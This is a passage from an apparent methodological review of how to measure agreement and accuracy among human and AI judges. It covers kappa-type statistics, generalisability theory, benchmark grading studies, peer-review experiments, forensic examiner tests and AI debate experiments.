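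The label for the level of agreement also depends on the statistic. In the personality-disorder study that compared kappa with AC1, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses, which would make their agreement "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the kappa labels do not apply to AC1.

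How much agreement is enough depends on the decision. A kappa of 0.4 may be adequate for comparing two AI systems over a thousand outputs if the disagreements are random, because they largely cancel out. But judgements with that level of agreement would be a poor basis for rejecting one person's proof.

### Ordered grades

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. For ordered grades, *weighted kappa* gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

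weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance).

The most common penalty is the square of the number of grades by which the two judges differ. Suppose two referees each sort 100 proofs into reject, revise and accept, using these grades 30, 40 and 30 times. They agree on 60 proofs, so ordinary kappa is 0.39. The average penalty expected by chance is 1.2. If they differ by one grade on each of the other 40 proofs, the average penalty is 0.4 and weighted kappa is 0.67. If instead, on each of the other 40, one referee rejects and the other accepts, the average penalty is 1.6 and weighted kappa is −0.33, which is worse than chance.

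Rao and Callison-Burch tested an AI judge on chatbot conversations and found that its ratings on ordered scales matched the reference label exactly 38% to 58% of the time, but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Its weighted kappa was 0.72 for how natural the replies sounded. For factual accuracy, it matched the reference 87% of the time, and its ordinary kappa was 0.64. The two kappa statistics penalise errors differently, so the higher value for naturalness does not show that the AI judge was better at assessing it.

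Weighted kappa can also hide the disagreements that matter most. On First Proof's scale, a disagreement between minor and major revisions changes the verdict, but it carries the same penalty as one between essentially flawless and minor revisions, which does not. Organisers who care about the verdict should also calculate ordinary kappa on pass or fail.

### Many judges and missing verdicts

*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of judges, even if each sees only some of the outputs:

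alpha = 1 − (disagreement within outputs) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose three referees judge five proofs as follows.

| Proof | Referee A | Referee B | Referee C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail |
| 3 | fail | fail | – |
| 4 | pass | – | fail |
| 5 | – | fail | – |

Proof 5 is excluded because it has only one verdict, which leaves ten verdicts, six passes and four fails. The share of verdict pairs that disagree is 0 for proofs 1 and 3, two-thirds for proof 2 and 1 for proof 4. Weighting each proof by its number of verdicts gives an average disagreement of (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1)/10, or 0.40. Two verdicts drawn at random from all ten would differ with probability 48/90, or 0.53, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.53, or 0.25. For numerical scores, the squared difference replaces the count of disagreements. A lopsided pass rate also lowers alpha, since the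 prevalence problem affects all kappa-like measures.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports alphas of 0.54 and 0.51 for 52 AI experts' ratings of how far AI could automate work tasks and how much human involvement the tasks would need. At least two experts rated each task. The team arranged extra reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together, which would have raised alpha if the team calculated it after those reviews.

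### Scores

For scores, the usual statistic is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between outputs:

ICC = (variance between outputs) / (variance between outputs + variance among scores of the same output).

A low ICC does not necessarily mean that judges disagree a lot. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) analyses first-round ratings at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference with public reviews. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, while the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, as more papers clustered near the acceptance threshold. The formula therefore gives a lower ICC for 2025 (about 0.19) than for 2023 (about 0.24), even though reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less.

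Some versions of the ICC ignore differences in severity between judges. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (2026), two instructors scored 930 student answers out of 15, with an ICC of 0.82. This ICC measures consistency, so it would be just as high if one instructor had given every answer three points fewer. If answers must reach a fixed pass mark, researchers should use the absolute-agreement version, which counts such a gap as error. They should also report the size of the differences in points. ChatGPT's ICC with the instructors' average was 0.76, but its limits of agreement, the range expected to hold about 95% of the differences, ran from 4.2 points below that average to 4.0 above it.

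### Choosing the number of judges

The ICC lumps all disagreement together. *Generalisability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, divides it by source, so that organisers can see which source to reduce. Here are invented variances for proofs scored out of 10:

| Source of variance | Size |
|---|---|
| Real differences between proofs | 4.0 |
| Some judges are harsher overall | 0.5 |
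| Some versions of the rubric are harsher overall | 0.2 |
| Judges rank the proofs differently | 1.5 |
| Rubric versions rank the proofs differently | 0.5 |
| Occasion (such as a judge's mood that day) and everything else | 1.0 |

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to AI raters, distinguishes two kinds of error. *Relative error* includes only sources of error that change how the outputs rank. *Absolute error* also includes differences in how severe the judges are, which matter when there is a fixed pass mark or when different judges read different outputs.

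Averaging over more judges, rubric versions or readings shrinks the matching part of the error. With J judges, R rubric versions and N readings of each proof in total,

relative error = 1.5/J + 0.5/R + 1.0/N.

The *generalisability coefficient* is the real variance divided by the real variance plus the relative error, here 4/(4 + relative error). It measures how closely the ranking would match one based on unlimited similar judges, rubrics and occasions.

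| Design | Readings per proof | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one reading | 1 | 0.57 |
| One judge, three occasions | 3 | 0.63 |
| Three judges | 3 | 0.75 |
| Five judges | 5 | 0.80 |
| Six judges | 6 | 0.81 |
| Six judges, three on each of two rubric versions | 6 | 0.86 |

An organiser who wants a coefficient of 0.80 therefore needs five judges. Adding a second version of the rubric then helps more than adding a sixth judge. With a single version, no number of judges can raise the coefficient above 0.89, because the quirks of its wording affect them all. Five judges still leave an absolute error variance of 1.3, or a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a proof that scores one point above the pass mark could easily belong below it.

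The variances have to come from a pilot study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in actual use. But a pilot that is too small gives unreliable estimates. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used 30 writers, seven AI raters and only two human raters, so its estimate of how much human raters differ in severity depends on a single pair.

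The calculation changes when the aim is to compare AI systems rather than individual outputs, because a judge who favours one system's style will bring that preference to every rating. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only adding judges, not test items, reduces this error. A benchmark with 5,000 outputs and one judge may be less trustworthy than one with 500 outputs and five judges.

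### Experts who judge AI work

For GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts compared AI work with a human professional's work without being told which was which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that each comparison took over an hour on average. A preference for the AI's work counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. It averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between an AI grader and the experts. Both figures exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks because the AI grader was unlikely to grade them reliably.

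Weighted kappa and alpha both handle ordered scores, though Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the ordering makes kappa and alpha less suitable here. On this scale, two experts who picked scores at random, both using the same probabilities, would agree at least 50% of the time, so chance-corrected agreement is at most 0.42.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which Patwardhan and colleagues think is because those models' work was easier to tell apart from the human's. Chance could account for part of this. If experts prefer the human's work 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of comparisons by chance. The blinding was also imperfect, since Grok's work sometimes mentioned Grok by name. Experts who recognise a model may agree because they share an opinion of it.

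In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, physicians judge whether an AI answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

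In Borgohain and Mariathas's variance analysis, differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance, while differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Replacing a few harsh or lenient physicians would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. When they removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

They treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgements. This overstates the noise, because their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers that physicians agreed about. The disagreement rate implies that disagreement makes up about 60% of the total variance. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of that disagreement comes from physicians who would grade it differently on another day. The share could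 be large, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that follows HealthBench's approach, had two separate groups of physicians grade 23 model runs on 250 cases. It measures agreement with *macro-F1*, which averages agreement on "met" verdicts with agreement on "not met" verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. In Set 1 above, macro-F1 would be 0.65 despite the 92% raw agreement. The groups' agreement varied with the model being graded. Macro-F1 fell below 0.6 in about 5% to 7% of cases for each of the three models with the highest agreement, but in over 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. An agreement figure from one model's answers may therefore not apply to another's.

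*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as animations and floor plans. Three evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept each piece of work, and the majority verdict was final. The paper reports 94.4% agreement as a sign of high reliability. But the six agents passed only 0.8% to 2.5% of projects, so someone who failed every project without opening it would have matched the final verdict at least 97.5% of the time. If the 94.4% is the share of evaluator pairs who agreed on pass or fail, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is probably between 0.15 and 0.35.

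The evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing the better one or calling them equal. They agreed on 56.9% of these comparisons, against 33% by chance if all three answers were equally common. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so in most disagreements one evaluator chose a winner and another called the pair equal. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on pass or fail to fall as AI work becomes more complex. The evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each verdict, while the human professionals took an average of 29 hours to do the work.

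### Two committees for the same papers

In a well-known 2014 experiment on agreement, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, had two independent committees review the same set of papers, about a tenth of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that they split the reviewers at random but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand to keep the expertise balanced. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers.

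*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers. Both committees accepted 99 papers, and they disagreed on 203 (23.0%). Each committee therefore rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Kappa was 0.34. These figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31.

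The same experiment gives a real example of the prevalence problem. One committee chose 29 papers as highlights of the conference and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on whether a paper was a highlight for 95% of the papers, but their kappa was 0.08.

Raw agreement makes these studies look very different from one another, but correcting for chance brings them much closer together.

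| Study | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 71% | 0.42 at most |
| HealthBench | 78% | about 0.36 |
| Remote Labor Index, pass or fail | 94% | about 0.15–0.35 |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 74% | 0.31 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 77% | 0.34 |

Two studies from 2026 estimate how often two committees would disagree, without running a second committee. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a model to 134,912 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 and simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the years. Huang also tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, where it predicted 21.9% disagreement among the papers that reached a decision; the actual figure was 26.6%. One reason for the gap is that the public scores date from after the reviewers' discussion, so the model counts some of the agreement they reached by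 talking as a shared view of the paper's quality.

Arbuzov and colleagues used scores from before the discussion and did find a decline in agreement. In their simulations, a fresh set of reviewers would again accept 56% of the accepted papers in 2023 but only 47% in 2027, compared with 32% for random choice. The two findings are compatible, since Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in the scores after discussion either. In their model, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027. The conference's reduction to about three reviews per paper and its change to a four-level scale together account for 4.7 of those points.

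### Agreement is not accuracy

During discussion at ICLR 2025, the correlation between two ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who changed their scores as often as real ones but learned nothing new about the papers. The correlation still rose to 0.26, while the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real reviewers may learn something from the authors' replies, so the simulation shows only that agreement can rise while decisions get worse. But if discussion brought reviewers much closer to the truth, it should also bring separate committees closer to each other. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after.

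Fukui credits Löwe with showing that agreement between journal referees in mathematics cannot show whether they can recognise a correct proof. A referee rejects a paper if it contains a fatal error, but also if the result seems dull or unsuitable. The recommendation combines both judgements, and agreement statistics cannot separate them.

The table compares two imaginary journals where two referees judge each paper independently. Referees never reject a correct paper for an error that isn't there.

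| | Journal A | Journal B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a fatal error | 20% | 44% |
| Fatal errors that a referee notices | 100% | 70% |
| Chance that a referee likes a paper that seems correct | 50% | 58% |
| Papers a referee recommends | 40% | 40% |
| Raw agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Recommended papers with a fatal error | 0% | 19% |

An outsider who saw only the recommendations could not tell the journals apart, even though A's referees catch every error and nearly one in five of B's recommended papers is wrong. The low kappa also does not show that the referees are bad at mathematics, since A's referees disagree only about taste.

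Asking for a separate verdict on correctness, as First Proof did in its third batch, removes this confusion. Agreement on that verdict is more informative, but referees can also agree because they all missed the same error. Estimating accuracy from agreement therefore requires assumptions about how judges' errors are related.

### When both verdicts are reasonable

Judges sometimes disagree when nothing has gone wrong, but all these statistics treat disagreement as a sign of error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a rating instruction allows more than one valid reading. For example, whether a remark is toxic may depend on the reader's culture.

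The first version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, by Guerdan and colleagues, gives three reasons why two judges may disagree. They may interpret the task differently, one of them may have been careless, or both may think that either answer is reasonable and pick different ones. In the last case they hold the same view, but a form that allows only one answer records a disagreement. The paper therefore suggests asking judges to select every answer they consider reasonable. If each judge selects both "pass" and "fail", the form shows they agree that either answer is reasonable.

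When a case has more than one reasonable answer, people and AI models forced to pick one may choose differently, so an AI judge can lose marks for an answer the human raters also considered reasonable. This can lead an organiser to choose a worse judge. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, the usual validation method sometimes selected an AI judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues' method selected.

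The tasks in their first version concern qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, and the argument applies less well to correctness. Whether a proof step follows from the previous ones is not a matter of interpretation, though whether a gap is small enough for the proof to pass can be if the rubric doesn't settle it.

In medicine, the HealthBench data suggest that unclear medical evidence adds little to disagreement between judges. Physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the evidence was unclear and 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question left out information or used ambiguous wording. This effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but organisers can reduce that part without finding better judges, by supplying the missing details before grading starts.

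## How often judges are right when the answer is known

To measure how often judges are right, rather than how often they agree, experimenters need to know which outputs are correct without the judges knowing. Medical journals, crime laboratories and hospitals ran such tests before AI researchers did, giving experts tasks similar to their usual work.

### Planted errors in medical papers

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 peer reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of academic publishing, the experimenters took three papers that a journal had already accepted and put nine major and five minor errors into each. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average they reported 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about three in ten.

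That figure understates how often reviewers reach the right verdict, because one fatal error is enough to reject a paper, and a reviewer who has found one may not list the rest. But reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who didn't. Over 60% of them had noticed that the paper's randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

The trial also tested two kinds of training, a workshop and a self-taught package, and neither made much difference. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, reviewed 10 studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely papers reported their methods and results.

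Reviewers do no better with flaws that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. This rate and the one for planted flaws are both low, though they aren't strictly comparable, because leaving out a detail is a different fault from biased randomisation.

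### Fingerprints, bullets and the inconclusive verdict

Fingerprint examiners sometimes used to claim that their method was infallible, according to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*. In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues published the first large test of that claim. Each of the 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs, and the researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger.

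*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, a follow-up study, explains the task. Examiners first decide whether a print contains enough information to use. They then compare it with the second print and choose identification, exclusion or inconclusive. If the claim under test is that two prints match, a false identification is a false pass and a false exclusion is a false fail. These were the verdicts on prints that examiners considered good enough to identify someone:

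| Verdict | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 3,663 | 6 |
| Inconclusive | 1,856 | 455 |
| Exclusion | 450 | 3,622 |
| Total | 5,969 | 4,083 |

The error rates depend heavily on what one does with the 2,311 inconclusive verdicts.

| Treatment of inconclusive verdicts | False-identification rate | False-exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not errors | 0.15% | 7.5% |
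| Left out altogether | 0.17% | 10.9% |
| Counted as errors | 11.3% | 38.6% |

Ulery and colleagues used the first method. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president used the second for false identifications, reasoning that an examiner who reaches no conclusion will not testify to a match. The third method is too harsh if many of the prints were too poor to decide. But the first can reward evasion, since an examiner who calls every pair inconclusive has an error rate of zero.

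Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 volunteers on 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. For bullets, they estimated a false-positive rate of 0.656%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.305% to 1.42%, and a false-negative rate of 2.87%. But the examiners called about two-thirds of the bullet pairs from different guns inconclusive, and the false-positive rate includes those pairs in its denominator. When examiners did reach a decision on such a pair, they were wrong about 2% of the time, roughly three times the published rate.

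A small number of the examiners made most of the errors, so the average error rate describes few examiners well. A court would learn more from the testifying examiner's own record.

Fingerprint examiners avoid false identifications but make many more false exclusions as a result. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports the same pattern for palm prints, with a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.5% in a test of 226 examiners. This caution makes sense if a wrong identification could send an innocent person to prison. A referee who applied it to AI-written proofs would accept few wrong ones but reject many correct ones.

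Few forensic examiners seem to know how often people in their field make mistakes. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines. Their estimates of the false-positive rate for comparisons of patterns such as fingerprints ranged from "impossible" to one in two, and 79% could not give a source for their estimates. Without a measured record, even experienced people have little to base a confidence report on.

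### When the truth is an expert panel

In some fields, judgements can't be checked against a physical fact, such as which finger left a print. In 2015 Joann Elmore and colleagues compared 115 pathologists' diagnoses of breast biopsies with a reference diagnosis, the consensus of three specialists. Each pathologist read 60 slides, one per case, from a pool of 240 cases.

The pathologists agreed with the panel in 75% of their 6,900 diagnoses. They agreed on 96% of the invasive cancers and 87% of the benign slides without abnormal cells, but on only 48% of the slides with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it). They chose a less serious diagnosis than the panel in 35% of the atypia readings and a more serious one in 17%.

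Some of these disagreements may not be errors. The three specialists independently gave the same diagnosis in only 75% of the cases and settled the others by discussion. A pathologist who disagreed with them about atypia may have interpreted a vague boundary differently. The 96% agreement on invasive cancer is good evidence of accuracy, but the 48% on atypia reflects both the pathologists' mistakes and uncertainty in the standard. This matters for AI evaluation because the "correct" label on a prose proof or a piece of medical advice usually comes from a panel too.

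### Experts and outsiders

GPQA, a 2023 AI benchmark by David Rein and colleagues, provides an early measurement of specialists' accuracy. Specialists wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Other specialists in the same field answered about 65% correctly, or 74% after the researchers discounted mistakes that the specialists recognised once they saw the answer. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

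Time and a search engine were therefore a poor substitute for expertise in the subject. The result also limits how much we should trust one expert's verdict. Specialists disagreed with the answer key on about a third of the questions, even though the questions had settled answers that another specialist could explain.

The 65% figure is a better guide to expert accuracy than the often-quoted figure of about 81%, which comes from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The researchers selected these questions partly because both specialists who checked them had agreed with the answer key, or had come to agree after seeing it, and selecting questions this way raises the experts' score.

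### The first debate experiments

An AI system might supply expertise that a judge lacks, but it might also mislead the judge. Researchers have tested two arrangements. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer. In most experiments the adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers will be right half the time.

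Early results conflicted on whether debate helps judges. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who could quote from a story that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after one-sided advice. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

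These judges could not see the evidence, so a debater could help by quoting the right passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. Some of the gain therefore came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments. A referee with a complete proof already has all the evidence and needs help checking the argument.

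### Debate about controversial claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. Of these, 34 held mainstream views and 34 were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Published research had settled whether each claim was true.

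The judge first gave a verdict of true or false and a confidence from 0 to 100. The AI system or systems, all versions of GPT-4o, then argued for three rounds, during which the judge could question them. The systems could cite both reliable and misleading sources, which the judge could not look up. The judge then gave a final verdict and confidence. Each session took about 11 minutes, and there were 448 sessions of each kind.

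| | Correct before | Correct after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| One-sided advice | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Lower Brier scores are better, and a judge who reports 50% every time gets 0.25. The judges scored worse than that before they heard any arguments, and just below 0.25 after a debate. But someone who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would have scored 0.21, so even after a debate the judges would have done better to report the same number every time. The confidence scale may partly explain these scores. With two possible answers, nobody should be less than 50% confident in the one they chose, yet some judges reported 40% or lower. They may have been rating their knowledge of the topic instead.

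The small drop in accuracy after one-sided advice is the net result of two large, opposite effects. Rahman and colleagues report sessions with right and wrong advisers separately. Their combined figures show that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser defended the correct answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended the wrong one. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser defended the wrong one.

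One-sided advice lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% but raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with one-sided advice, compared with 8.6% of sessions with debate. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session also became more confident, by 20 points with one-sided advice and about 10 points with debate.

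The comparison between the two arrangements has a serious weakness, because the debate judges were practised and hand-picked. All 68 judges did the one-sided sessions first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges didn't know much more at the start, since their initial accuracy was only about two points higher. But people who think carefully about arguments are likely to gain more from hearing them, so the ten-point gap in final accuracy probably overstates the benefit of debate.

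### A cleaner comparison

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each of their 507 participants only one session (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). The topics were less familiar than COVID-19 and included supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror molecules, which are mirror images of the molecules found in living things.

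Before reading any arguments, each person chose between two general statements about the topic. For example, they chose between the claim that humans have built aircraft that fly at the speed of sound or faster and the claim that nobody has managed it reliably. The researchers used this choice to recruit roughly equal numbers of people who started with a true belief and people who started with a false one. Participants then judged a more specific pair of statements, gave their confidence, read the arguments and judged again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments for both sides.

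| | People | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| One-sided advice | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

One-sided advice made people much surer without making them more accurate. Eighteen of the 80 people switched from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, about as many as if they had followed an adviser who was wrong half the time. In the debate group, 19 switched from wrong to right and only four from right to wrong. People whose general belief was false gained the most, from 20% correct to 44%.

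The strongest evidence for debate is the 19 corrections against four new mistakes, because it compares the same people's answers before and after the debate. The debate group's final accuracy is weaker evidence. With 92 people, 57.6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than chance. Their nine-point lead over the advice group has a margin of error of about 15 points, and they started ten points behind, which left more room for improvement.

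Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Among people who judged debates either alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right. About 28% of the sample reported a confidence of at least 85, and 75% of those judges were right. But even they were overconfident by at least ten points.

Carro and colleagues also tried AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Work by Elasky and colleagues on code and logic puzzles may explain the difference. They let an AI critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer. In three of five pairings of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the AI judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and made no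 difference. A single critique worked about as well as a full exchange of rebuttals. If the same is true of people, one good list of objections would help a referee, but only if the critic can find errors that the referee would miss.

### Advice that is usually right

In practice, people use AI systems that are usually right, which makes the mistakes harder to notice. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this situation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The questions in both experiments covered medicine or surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on three questions in four.

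In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with the model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but gave no clear advantage overall. Their Brier score was worse, at 0.376 against 0.329 for those who had not read the arguments.

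That seems to contradict Rahman and colleagues, who found that hearing both sides improved the score. The difference is probably due to how often the adviser was right. Deferring to a random adviser gives 50% accuracy, so anything that makes people defer less will help them. But deferring to a model that is right 75% of the time is a good strategy, and doubting it worsens people's scores on the three questions in four where it is right. An organiser who wants to catch a model's rare mistakes may therefore have to accept worse average scores. Scores can only be safely compared within each study, because some researchers calculate Brier scores by adding the errors for both answers, which doubles them.

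For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then did about 20 minutes of their own research online. Half of them also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide that research. All the freelancers were paid $17.50 per question, and those in a later wave earned another $15 for each correct answer.

The group without the list of suggested questions got 74% right and the group with it got 73%. Specialists thought that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, which may explain why the list did not help. Ten other people saw no AI answer and got 73% right using only web searches. So the model's answer alone, 20 minutes of research alone, and both together all led to about the same accuracy. Two of those ten people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people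 who had seen the model's answers. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but their skill at research clearly varied widely.

Researching the model's answer also made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. Most claims in a wrong answer are true. If an answer rests on ten claims and one is false, somebody who checks five at random has an even chance of missing the false one. A judge would do better to look first for the claim that would make the answer wrong if it were false.

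### Does haste cause errors?

The experiments give only weak evidence that judges make errors because they rush. Twenty minutes of research made people surer of wrong answers, and half an hour did little to help the outsiders who attempted GPQA. None of these experiments randomly gave some judges more time than others, so they can't separate the effect of time from other factors. How judges use their time seems to matter at least as much as the amount they have.

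Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a trade-off that applies even to a judge with plenty of time: more checks catch more faults, but, as with a rubric that requires every criterion, each check is another chance to fail correct work by mistake. Suppose an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts using 100 requirements, at least one of which fails if the schedule is faulty. Checking one requirement at random has at least a 1% chance of exposing the fault. After 50 such checks, a schedule with one conflict still has about a 60% chance of passing. If the organiser misreads 1% of correct entries, a perfect schedule also has only about a 60% chance of passing all 50.

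Splitting a long argument into short steps does not necessarily solve the problem either. The same paper describes an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The paper also cites a study of fact-checking in which AI explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

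### When the answer key is wrong

All these measurements depend on the experimenters knowing the truth, and sometimes they don't. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and did not have specialists check them. One statement they used to decide who held a true belief was that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Whether this is true depends on whether a printed piece of tissue counts as an organ.

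The best-known dispute concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. That July, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. For example, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth as of 2002 was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only a few atoms of oganesson have ever existed, each for a few milliseconds, and that theory predicts it is neither a gas nor noble.

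The benchmark's organisers ran their own expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and put the rate of doubtful answers at about 18%, lower than FutureHouse's figure. They called this expert disagreement and considered it normal for such difficult questions. The two figures partly measure different things, because FutureHouse looked for conflicts with the literature and the organisers asked whether experts rejected the answer.

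The organisers made this problem worse by keeping only questions that leading AI models had failed. Suppose people submit 100 questions, five of which have a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 76 of the 95 sound questions but probably keeps all five bad ones, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong. The official answer is then wrong for five of the remaining 24 questions, or 21%, up from 5%. Reviewers could have caught these errors, but they did not have to verify an author's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes, so haste probably did matter here.

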